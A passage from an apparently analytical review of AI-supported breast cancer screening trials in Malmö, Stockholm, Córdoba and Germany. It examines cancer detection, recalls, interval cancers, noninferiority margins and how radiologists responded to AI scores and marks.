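| 10H | 490 | Two | Yes | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |
| No score | 306 | Two | No | 5 (1.6%) | 0 | 0% |

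One radiologist read each exam on the single-reading list, and if that radiologist cleared the woman, nobody else looked at her exam. Very few of these exams showed cancer. Readers found a cancer in about one in 200 exams in the control group, one in 1,000 on the single-reading list, and one in 5,000 among the exams with a low-risk score. Twelve of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 exams a year, so one who read only low-risk exams would find roughly one cancer a year.

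On the double-reading list, by contrast, one exam in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis, radiologists had AI marks to check, and a colleague also read each exam. On the 10H exams, readers found cancer in more than one woman in four. These 490 exams made up 1.2% of the total and contained 56% of the cancers that screening found.

Lång and colleagues built this contrast into the protocol to make use of the prevalence effect and automation bias. They expected readers to recall fewer healthy women when they knew an exam came from a low-risk group, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it came from a high-risk group. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias".

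The readers still recalled 259 women whose exams the software had scored as low risk, and these women account for about two-fifths of the false positives in the AI group. Some of these recalls had little to do with the images. Across the whole single-reading list, 114 of the 440 recalls were for symptoms that the women themselves had reported, such as a lump.

At the other end of the scale, readers were told to recall women with 10H exams unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They cleared 61% of these women, so the exception must have covered most of the group. Hernström and colleagues found almost the same share in the full trial. They take this as evidence that radiologists need the final say, because recalling every woman with a 10H exam would have produced hundreds of extra false positives. The high PPV among those recalled suggests that the readers chose well, but it doesn't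 show that the women they cleared were free of cancer. If readers missed any cancers in this trial by relying too little on AI, this group is an obvious place to look for them. The researchers are reviewing the interval cancers to see which were already visible on the screening images.

### Fewer readings and more cancers

The 2023 analysis was a safety check. Because only one radiologist read most exams in the AI group, the researchers feared that screening would find fewer cancers. They planned to consider stopping the trial if detection fell from the usual 5 per 1,000 women to 3. After 80,033 women had joined, detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance (p=0.052), so the trial had so far shown only that detection had not fallen sharply. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, and 1.5%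 of women in each group had false-positive results.

Reading workload was 44% lower with AI (46,345 readings, compared with 83,231 without). The AI group's total can be reconstructed by counting one reading for each exam on the single-reading list, two for each exam that scored 10 or had no score, and two more for each consensus discussion. The saving therefore follows almost automatically from the decision to give 92% of exams one reader. The researchers had worried that lone readers would grow anxious and send more exams to consensus, which would have reduced the saving, but the share sent was almost the same in both groups (4.0% with AI, 3.9% without).

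Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 exams an hour. This treats all readings as equally long, although in the Dutch eye-tracking experiment radiologists with AI spent more than twice as long on medium-high-risk exams as on low-risk ones. Since the readings eliminated were mostly of lower-risk exams, the saving in hours is probably somewhat less than 44%.

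The table gives the results for everyone in the trial, from the 2025 and 2026 papers.

| | AI group (53,043 women) | Control group (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, including consensus | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
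| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, screening found 29% more cancers, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) of 9% to 51% more. Radiologists recalled 83 more women, and 76 more women turned out to have cancer, so there were seven more false positives. In the CADET II trial, by contrast, the old computer-aided detection added recalls but no cancers. The small rise in recalls in MASAI came from image findings, for which recalls rose from 847 to 941, while recalls for reported symptoms fell slightly.

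The advantage in detection grew during the trial, from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the full analysis. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to reading with AI and trusted it more as they learned what happened to the women they recalled. That is plausible, but chance could also explain the growth. Subtracting the earlier totals leaves 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 or so women, and counts that small vary a lot.

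The benefit of finding more cancers depends on which cancers they are. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, no more than 20 mm across (226 with AI, 168 without), and had not spread to the lymph nodes. AI-supported screening also found 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never would. Each group had three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, while high-grade cases rose from 20 to 32 with AI. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, which rose from 67 to 100. Finding some of the extra cancers early was therefore probably valuable, but others may never have caused the woman any trouble.

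### What "noninferior" means, and the 12% reduction

Interval cancers are a better test of whether screening misses fewer of the cancers that matter. They were the trial's primary outcome, chosen in advance, and determined its sample size.

MASAI was a noninferiority trial. It was designed to test whether screening with AI would do about as well as double reading on interval cancers, not whether it would reduce them. The designers thought this would be acceptable because AI would save so much reading. In a noninferiority trial, researchers first choose a margin, the largest worsening they would tolerate. In MASAI the margin was 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. At the control group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, that would be 2.11 per 1,000, or 35 more interval cancers among 100,000 women. The new method counts as noninferior if the whole confidence interval lies below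 the margin.

Gommers and colleagues found that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with ordinary double reading, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was noninferior. For every 100 interval cancers with double reading, the data are compatible with anything from 65 to 118 with AI. By the standard approximation, which reproduces the published interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group (84 instead of 82) would have pushed the upper end past 1.20. Equal numbers in the two groups would also have failed the test, because the confidence interval is wide with so few interval cancers.

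The "12% reduction" also comes from the ratio of 0.88. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries The Lancet's announcement, presents the reduction as an effect of AI, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* lists it among the findings. Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (2026) wrongly refers to "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

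The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial did not establish that AI was the reason. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates includes 1, the value for no difference. The p-value was 0.41, so if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in about four trials out of ten. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports the same result as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (confidence interval 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant. A trial would need roughly ten times as many women to detect a true 12% reduction reliably.

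The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, and even the largest difference, in aggressive subtypes, could be due to chance. The counts therefore don't establish Lång's claim in the announcement that earlier detection "led to" fewer aggressive or advanced cancers between screenings. Still, all three differences favour the AI group, and together with the extra cancers found at screening they make a real benefit more likely than not.

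The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p=0.031), but it isn't quite independent proof that screening missed fewer cancers, because finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if none of them would have become an interval cancer. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without, including interval cancers in both totals. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so the extra detection alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

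Randomisation should have produced two groups with about the same amount of cancer, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Screening with AI found 76 more, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Unless the difference is due to chance, most of the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have been diagnosed after follow-up ended, perhaps at the next screening round, or never. If they were simply found earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers diagnosed in later years. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team plans to study the next round.

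### Sorting, scores, marks and reading alone

The AI group differed from the control group in several ways at once. Most exams had one reader instead of two, and the lists were sorted by risk. Readers could see the scores, as well as marks on about a quarter of the exams, and had an instruction about the 10H group. Because the trial compared this whole package with ordinary double reading, it provides little evidence about triage with hidden scores or about adding marks to full double reading.

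Removing a reader doesn't find cancers, so the increase in detection must have come from something else in the package or from chance. Most of it probably arose on the double-reading list, which contained 85% of the cancers found and where both groups had two readers. The marks may have shown readers cancers they had overlooked, or a score of 10 may have made them look harder and recall more readily. The published results are consistent with either explanation.

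Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged rate of false positives that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias. The unchanged rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems because, as they note, single reading tends to produce fewer false positives than double reading. AI could therefore have added false positives while the loss of the second reader removed a similar number. The false-positive rate also doesn't measure the most important error on the single-reading list, which is clearing a woman with cancer because her score was low.

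An indirect check on that error is somewhat reassuring. In the retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, where the original readers had not seen any AI score, 10 to 13% of the cancers that screening found had scored below 10. The same share of the 203 cancers in the control group in 2023 would be 20 to 26 cancers. Readers in the AI group, working alone, found 36. The comparison is loose, because fewer exams scored 10 in Malmö than the scale intended, which moves some cancers onto the single-reading list. Even so, if low scores had made readers much less careful, they should have found fewer cancers than expected. Thirty of the 36 cancers were in exams that scored 8 or 9, where readers had marks to help them. The other six were in exams that scored 1 to 7, too few to show whether low scores affected readers there.

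A better answer may come from the control group's exams, which the software did not analyse during the trial. Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running it on them. The team can then compare how the two groups of readers handled exams with the same score. For exams that score 10, both groups had two readers, so a difference would reflect the combined effect of scores, marks, sorting and the 10H instruction. For exams that score 1 to 7, neither group had marks, so a difference would come from the low-risk label or from having one reader instead of two in the AI group.

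Even this comparison can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of single reading, because every exam labelled low-risk was also read by one radiologist instead of two. Separating them would take a trial with another group, in which AI sorts the exams but radiologists don't see the scores. The exams for one reader and for two would also have to be mixed in a single list, or radiologists could infer the score from which list an exam was in.

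### How far the results travel

All the reading took place at one unit, with one AI product and one model of mammography machine. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, lists these and the readers' experience as limitations, all of which the researchers acknowledge.

On the choice of product, Lång and colleagues reply that AI systems differ, but probably by less than radiologists do. They have also stored the trial's mammograms to test newer software on. Such tests can show how the software would have sorted the exams, but not what readers would have done with its advice. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a retrospective study of Norwegian screening data, found that a later version of Transpara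 gave 93.5% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. A newer version might therefore leave fewer cancers on the single-reading list without being better at picking out the ones that radiologists miss.

A more serious limitation is that most of the radiologists were experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read from the single-reading list. Lång and colleagues think this restriction barely affected the comparison, since it excluded one person. They agree that less experienced readers might do worse, because they generally have a higher rate of false positives, and say that the qualification for single reading will probably need revision. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues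 supports this concern, since inexperienced readers were much less accurate than very experienced ones when given wrong advice.

The recall rate in Malmö was also low by international standards, though normal for Sweden, as Hernström and colleagues point out. Radiologists who dismiss most of what the software rates as highly suspicious can keep false positives down. Those in a programme that recalls 5% of women might respond quite differently to the same scores and marks.

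Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis, two of the American radiologists Hall interviewed, stress that the trial covers a single round of screening. A more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers the first time a programme uses it, so detection may fall in later rounds, as Lång and colleagues also say.

How radiologists read may also change over time. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust in the AI helped radiologists find more cancers towards the end of the trial. Two years earlier, Lång and colleagues had warned that radiologists might come to rely on AI too much once studies showed it to be safe. The same radiologist could learn to take high scores seriously and, after thousands of low-risk exams without a cancer, stop looking closely at low-risk exams. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and their radiologists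 start using it knowing the trial's results. Of the radiologists who read for MASAI, only Lång, who led the trial, saw the 2023 results before enrolment ended.

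## Paired trials: AI as one of two readers in Stockholm, and unread low-risk exams in Córdoba

MASAI compared two separate groups of women, so its results depended partly on which women happened to be in each group. A paired trial removes that source of error by reading every exam both ways and comparing the decisions. Two large European trials of AI used this design. ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm tested replacing one of two readers with AI, and AITIC in Córdoba tested a strong form of triage in which nobody reads the low-risk exams.

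### How one exam can test two ways of reading

ScreenTrustCAD included 55,581 women who attended screening at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's AI system independently read every exam. If any of the three flagged an exam, two radiologists held a consensus discussion, where they could see the AI's scores and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman.

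Dembrower and colleagues then worked out what different combinations of readers would have achieved. For double reading, they counted the exams that either radiologist had flagged and followed those women through to diagnosis. For AI plus one radiologist, they counted the exams that the AI or the first radiologist had flagged and disregarded the second radiologist. A cancer that only the second radiologist flagged therefore counted only for double reading, while one that only the AI flagged counted only for AI plus one radiologist.

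Double reading found 250 cancers and AI plus one radiologist found 261. Only the AI flagged 19 of these cancers and only the second radiologist flagged 8, which accounts for the difference of 11. Both methods found all the others, so the comparison is precise. AI plus one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09. If the same totals had come from two separate groups of women, the interval would have run from about 0.88 to 1.24.

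Unlike MASAI, a paired trial can't show which method would leave fewer interval cancers, because every woman benefits from every reader. Some of the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged might have become interval cancers under ordinary double reading, but in the trial they were found at screening.

### More flags but fewer recalls

| | Two radiologists | AI and one radiologist | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
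|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams flagged | 4,104 (7.4%) | 4,972 (8.9%) | 3,162 (5.7%) | 6,002 (10.8%) |
| Women recalled | 1,629 (2.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 861 (1.5%) | 1,716 (3.1%) |
| False positives | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| PPV of recall | 15% | 17% | 29% | 16% |

Replacing the second radiologist with AI led to 21% more flagged exams, but 4% fewer recalls and 4% more detected cancers. The change removed from the flagged group 1,030 exams that only the second radiologist had flagged, from which the consensus radiologists had recalled 160 women, 8 of whom had cancer. It added 1,898 exams that only the AI had flagged, from which they recalled 87 women, 19 of whom had cancer. The net result was 868 more flagged exams, 73 fewer recalls and 11 more detected cancers.

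Recalls therefore fell because the consensus radiologists dismissed 95% of AI-only flags. If they had recalled women flagged only by AI as often as those flagged only by the second radiologist, recalls would have risen by about 8%. Per 100,000 women, replacing the second radiologist with AI saves 100,000 readings and adds 1,562 consensus discussions. Even if each discussion takes as long as five readings, the added discussions use less than a tenth of the time saved.

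The gain in cancers detected is small and rests on few women. With two fewer AI-only cancers, the confidence interval would have included 1. Only 5 of the 11 extra cancers were invasive, and chance could explain those. The trial's main aim, however, was to show noninferiority, defined as finding no more than 15% fewer cancers. This margin was chosen because an earlier study had found a gap of that size between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists. AI plus one radiologist easily met that standard.

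The researchers also influenced how many exams the AI flagged by setting its threshold before the trial. Using 6,625 older exams from two Stockholm hospitals, they chose the level at which AI plus one radiologist would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists. In the trial, AI plus one radiologist found 4% more, and Dembrower and colleagues conclude that a clinic may need to recalibrate the software after starting to use it.

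The column for AI alone shows nearly as many cancers as double reading and 47% fewer recalls, but radiologists made every recall decision. Two of them discussed each exam the AI flagged, knowing whether colleagues had flagged it too. If the AI were the only first reader, they would have to sort through all 3,162 flags without that information.

### Recalls according to who flagged the exam

In a second paper, published in *Radiology* in March 2025, Dembrower's team sorted the consensus decisions by which readers had flagged the exam. The results below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The counts in the last row and the cancer counts in the two rows above it are calculated from the published percentages and totals.

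| Who flagged the exam | Exams | Women recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists but not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | About 480 | About 395 (82.6%) | About 135 | 34.2% |

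(The totals are lower than in the trial's main results because this analysis covers 54,991 women. The 590 others account for 368 recalls, so many of them had probably reported a lump or another symptom.)

For every 1,000 exams that only the AI flagged, the consensus radiologists recalled 46 women, about 10 of whom had cancer, compared with 142 recalls and about 5 cancers for every 1,000 exams that only one radiologist flagged. Of the women recalled after an AI-only flag, 13% had invasive cancer, compared with 3% of those recalled after a flag by only one radiologist, so the AI was not finding only in situ cancers.

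The contrast was larger among exams with two flags. The consensus radiologists recalled women more often when a second radiologist had agreed with the first than when the AI had, although the AI's agreement was a far better sign of cancer. When both radiologists had flagged an exam and the AI had not, the consensus radiologists recalled 572 women per 1,000, and about 14 of those 572 had cancer. When one radiologist and the AI had flagged it, they recalled 386 per 1,000, and about 97 of those 386 had cancer.

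### Mistrust of the AI, or signs that are hard to see?

These figures seem to show that the consensus radiologists relied too little on the AI. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that an AI-only flag leaves these radiologists "nudged towards a negative decision", because they know that two colleagues have already looked at the images and found nothing. If so, the trial underestimates how many cancers the AI could help find. AuntMinnie quotes another explanation from the team, that the signs only the AI flags may be less obvious to a radiologist. In that case, the consensus radiologists may have treated every exam alike and seen less to worry about in the ones only the AI flagged.

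AI-only flags in Stockholm could have led to fewer recalls and a higher PPV even if the consensus radiologists applied one standard to every flag. Suppose they recalled every woman whose chance of cancer looked higher than 2%, whether AI or a radiologist had flagged her. If most AI-only flags were plainly harmless and a few were alarming once someone pointed them out, the consensus radiologists would recall few of these women and find cancer in a large share of those recalled. If a single radiologist's flags were mostly doubtful shapes just above the 2% line, they would recall more women and find cancer in a smaller share. A double standard would show up in the borderline cases, but PPV is an average over everyone recalled.

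There is some evidence that many AI flags are plainly harmless. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 Norwegian exams that two AI systems, one of them Lunit's, had both placed in the riskiest 5%. None of the women was diagnosed with cancer in the following six years. In about 70% of the exams, the software had marked only calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are common in healthy breasts. Two radiologists judged 56 of 60 exams normal when they had earlier mammograms to compare, and 35 of 60 when they didn't. They knew that none of the women had cancer, which must have made the exams easier to clear, but they knew this for both sets. Earlier images therefore probably give radiologists good reason to dismiss many AI flags.

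There is also evidence that the cancers flagged only by AI are hard for people to see. In the German study of AI as an extra reader, Lehnen and colleagues found that the software flagged 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, which often don't form a distinct lump, while the average radiologist flagged 7. Four of the nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were purely lobular. The software also found 92% of the cancers that appeared as architectural distortions, compared with 67% for the average radiologist.

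The German study also gives a rough idea of what would have happened if the Stockholm radiologists had recalled more of the women flagged only by AI. By subtraction, the German consensus radiologists recalled 149 of 861 such women, 10 of whom had cancer. That is 173 recalls and about 12 cancers per 1,000 AI-only flags, compared with 46 recalls and 10 cancers in Stockholm. If the Stockholm radiologists had been dismissing many visible cancers, a group that recalled women at almost four times the rate should have found many more. The software was different, the numbers are small, and cancer was more common among the German women. Even so, the comparison suggests most of the extra recalls in Stockholm would have been false positives.

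Some dismissed flags turn out to be cancers, however. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used exams from 50,000 women, screened at two British centres, whose later diagnoses were already known. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, following their normal procedure. They removed false alarms that the AI had raised, but they also overruled the AI on some women whose cancer was found between screening rounds or at the next one. In a Dutch retrospective study, described in AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, the exams that one reader plus AI would have recalled included 29 interval cancers and 38 that appeared later still. This combination would also have led to 70% more recalls than double reading, which is why programmes want somebody to filter the flags.

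The consensus radiologists were therefore probably right in most of their dismissals of AI-only flags, and it is unclear how often mistrust of the AI led them to miss a cancer. The case that they relied too little on the AI is stronger for exams flagged by the AI and one radiologist, because the suspicious sign was visible to at least one human reader. It may still have been fainter than a sign that both radiologists noticed, but nearly a tenth of these exams led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 70 of those flagged by both radiologists but not the AI.

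The consensus radiologists also gave the AI's low scores little weight. They recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged, almost half of all recalls in this analysis, and 18 of them had cancer. Requiring the AI's agreement would have spared 605 women a false positive but missed those 18 cancers. One cancer in 35 recalls is low by Swedish standards, but about six times the rate among all the women screened. Whether the radiologists relied on the AI too little depends on how many false positives a programme will accept to find one more cancer.

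Interval cancers should help show whether the consensus radiologists were right to dismiss the exams they did. They dismissed 1,800 exams flagged only by AI and 1,595 flagged by a single radiologist. Researchers can't use the paired design to compare interval cancers between reading methods, but they can compare them between these two groups of dismissed exams. If interval cancers are more common in the AI-only group, the radiologists dismissed the AI's flags too readily. If they are rare in both groups, there was little to gain from recalling more women. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up, which ended in May 2024 for the last women, but they do not appear to have published the results yet.

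Even those results would not show why a radiologist dismissed a particular flag. The software could have marked a real cancer that no radiologist would have recognised. A study could investigate this by showing consensus radiologists the same marked areas without telling them whether a colleague or the AI had marked them. If they then recalled more of the cases flagged by the AI, their knowledge of the source had affected the earlier decisions.

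### Two radiologists still read every exam

ScreenTrustCAD did not test how a radiologist reads when AI is the only other reader. Each radiologist in the trial knew that a colleague would read the same exam, so if one overlooked a cancer, the other radiologist or the AI could still detect it. In a clinic where AI has replaced the second radiologist, only one person looks at most exams. That could make the radiologist more careful, or less careful after some months if they come to assume that the software will detect anything subtle. Hiding the AI result during the first reading keeps a radiologist from copying a particular answer, but not from relying on the software in general.

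The consensus discussions would change too. In the trial, the AI and one radiologist flagged 632 exams, and 61 of those women had cancer. If the two radiologists contributed equally, the second one supplied the human flag for about 30 of these cancers. Without that reader, those exams would reach the discussion flagged only by the AI. The consensus radiologists in Stockholm recalled 39% of women when one radiologist had also flagged the exam and under 5% when only the AI had. Dembrower and colleagues credit AI plus one radiologist with all 30 cancers, but some of these women might not be recalled if only the AI had flagged their exams.

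On the other hand, with only one human reader, an AI-only flag would have one colleague's judgement against it instead of two, so the consensus radiologists might dismiss it less readily. The radiologists' experience should also matter. All 11 at the hospital took part, with a median of 17 years in the job, but the AI was new to them. They attended a workshop on what the scores and marks meant and learned the rest as they worked. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the hospital found the results good enough to replace one radiologist with AI in mid-2023.

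### Leaving low-risk exams unread in Córdoba

In Stockholm, the consensus radiologists kept recalls down by deciding which flagged exams led to a recall. Córdoba has no such step, and either reader alone can recall a woman. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, concludes that whether AI raises or lowers recalls appears to depend on the triage threshold and how disagreements are handled, not on the algorithm.

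Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran the AITIC trial between March 2022 and January 2024 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. They compared two strategies on the exams of 31,301 women, which OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes in detail. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara first scored the exams. Those scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal and went unread, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

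| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Women recalled | About 1,500 (4.8%) | About 1,720 (5.5%) |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000 women) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000 women) |
| PPV of recall | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Cancers found, as a share of exams read | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The number of readings fell by 63.6%, the share of exams with low scores, because every other exam kept both readers. Cancer detection rose by 15%, more than chance would explain. The two strategies together found 252 cancers: both found 174, only the AI strategy found 54 and only the standard strategy found 24. The AI strategy found 10% more invasive cancers (about 16) and 35% more in situ cancers (about 14), so nearly half of the gain was in situ cancers, which might never have harmed the woman.

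Recalls rose by almost the same proportion as cancers detected. The researchers had set a noninferiority margin of 5% for the recall rate, so they would accept a rise from 4.8% to about 5.0%. The rate rose to 5.5%, so the AI strategy failed this test. (Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed, but a 14.8% increase exceeds the 5% limit.) The AI strategy led to about 220 more recalls, of which about 190 were false positives.

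The radiologists' work changed more than the overall recall rate suggests. Under the AI strategy, all recalls came from the 11,384 exams that radiologists read, so they recalled about 15% of the women whose exams they saw. They found a cancer in one exam in 50, compared with one in 158 under the standard strategy. Because triage had made cancer three times as common in the exams they read, we would expect more recalls from the prevalence effect alone.

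The net figure also understates the increase in recalls among the exams that were read, because leaving exams unread removes any recalls they would have led to. In MASAI, radiologists recalled 0.9% of women with scores of 1 to 7. If the standard strategy in Córdoba recalled the same share of women whose exams went unread with AI, leaving those exams unread prevented about 180 recalls, and the radiologists using AI recalled about 400 more women from the remaining exams than their colleagues did without it.

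Triage is probably not the main reason, though, because an earlier study in Córdoba found the same increase of 0.7 percentage points without it. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the programme's radiologists read every exam with AI marks, and the recall rate was 6.1%, compared with 5.4% in the year before. This suggests that AI support made readers more willing to recall women. The study is weaker evidence than a paired trial because it compared different women in different years, and the year without AI began in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

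### Ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis

The extra cancers and recalls came almost entirely from one type of exam. In AITIC, 17,333 women had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had digital breast tomosynthesis, in which the X-ray tube moves in an arc and a computer reconstructs the breast as a stack of thin slices. The radiologist can scroll through the slices, so overlapping tissue hides less. Women were sent to one machine or the other by chance, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, so the two groups should be similar.

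With ordinary mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. These increases amount to about 28 cancers and 225 recalls, close to the trial's total increase in each. With tomosynthesis, neither rate changed much, while the number of readings fell by 65.5%. A programme that uses tomosynthesis could therefore reduce reading work without recalling more women, while one that uses ordinary mammography would have to weigh the extra cancers found against the extra recalls.

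AI support may add less to tomosynthesis because radiologists can already see most of what the AI would mark, or because the software sorts tomosynthesis exams less well. The cancers in the unread exams suggest the second explanation. The earlier Córdoba study doesn't support the first, since detection there rose more with tomosynthesis (from 5.8 to 9.6 per 1,000) than with ordinary mammography (from 5.7 to 8.1). AITIC deserves more weight because it compared both strategies on the same women, but the disagreement leaves the difference between the two types of exam unsettled.

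### The 11 cancers in the unread exams

The standard strategy found cancer in 11 of the 19,917 women whose exams the AI strategy left unread. Nine of the 11 had tomosynthesis. Based on the share of unread exams for each type, the rate was about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis exams and 0.2 per 1,000 unread ordinary mammograms.

The Córdoba figure for ordinary mammograms bears on whether a low AI score makes a radiologist less careful, which MASAI left open. In MASAI, where a single radiologist who knew the score read each low-risk exam, 6 cancers were found among 30,464 exams scored 1 to 7, also 0.2 per 1,000. In Córdoba, two radiologists who had no AI score found cancers at the same rate in exams with the same scores from the same generation of software. If low scores had made the Swedish readers much less careful, they should have found fewer. This is only weak evidence, because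 the comparison rests on 2 cancers in Córdoba and 6 in MASAI, and the two populations were different.

The 11 cancers were hard to find. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a statement by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that 10 of them (91%) had each been detected by only one of the two standard readers. A single reader would therefore have found about six. Finding all 11 took almost 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use that time elsewhere, particularly if it uses ordinary mammography, which took nearly 11,000 readings per cancer.

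ScreenPoint Medical compares these 11 cancers with the 54 that radiologists missed without AI. That comparison makes the software look better than it was, because the AI strategy missed 24 cancers in total. The other 13 were in exams that two radiologists read with AI support and cleared, although the standard readers had recalled the women. The AI may have falsely reassured someone in a few of these cases. But two pairs of radiologists would disagree about some cancers even without AI, and this variation must also account for part of the 54. The net gain of 30 detected cancers is the fairer measure, since the variation should roughly cancel out.

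As in Stockholm, no woman in the trial had to depend on the AI strategy alone. Two radiologists read all the "unread" exams under the standard strategy, so the women with those 11 cancers were still diagnosed. Almost three-quarters of the trial's readings were of the full, unsorted list, so the radiologists were not yet working in a service where they saw only the riskiest third of exams. Women with symptoms could not take part, whereas a quarter of the recalls from MASAI's single-reading list were for symptoms that women had reported. A programme that left exams unread would need another way to follow up a lump that a woman mentioned to the radiographer.

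Leaving low-risk exams unread would also remove the person who notices when an image is blurred or omits part of the breast. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, therefore want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme adopts this strategy. ScreenPoint Medical says its European certificate and American clearance cover Transpara only as an aid to a doctor reading the exam.

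## Voluntary use in German screening: what radiologists did with "normal" labels and late warnings

Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study decided for themselves, one exam at a time, how to use AI, whereas a trial protocol determined its use in Malmö, Stockholm and Córdoba. Eisemann and colleagues followed ordinary screening at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023 and analysed the exams of 461,818 women. The 119 radiologists had all levels of experience, and the sites used mammography machines from five manufacturers.

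The AI was part of a viewer made by the Berlin company Vara. Radiologists use a viewer to open the images and record their judgement, and they could also use their existing one, which had no AI. An exam counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report from Vara's viewer (260,739 women), and towards the control group if neither did (201,079 women). For 59% of the AI group, only one reader used Vara's viewer, and the other did not see the AI results. So PRAIM mostly compares one assisted and one unassisted reader with two unassisted ones.

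### A label before the reading and an alert after it

Vara's software has two functions, which run on separate AI models. One model is tuned to miss as few cancers as possible and picks out the least suspicious exams, about 60% of the total, which the worklist labels "normal". The other is tuned to raise few false alarms and picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The remaining exams, nearly 40%, get no help from the AI.

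Radiologists can see the "normal" label before they open an exam, and they can choose a tab that shows only exams with this label, one after another, so they can read them faster. The alert appears only after a radiologist has judged a highly suspicious exam to be normal.

Even so, the radiologist gets some AI advice during the first reading. If an exam has no label, the radiologist knows that the software did not classify it as clearly normal, but doesn't know whether an alert is pending.

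The "normal" label identifies low-risk exams well. Only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that screening found were in labelled exams, a rate of one in about 5,800, compared with one in 70 for the other exams. Radiologists who worked through the "normal" tab created for themselves a low-risk list like the one in the MASAI trial's design, although in Germany two radiologists still read every exam.

### Radiologists who switched viewers

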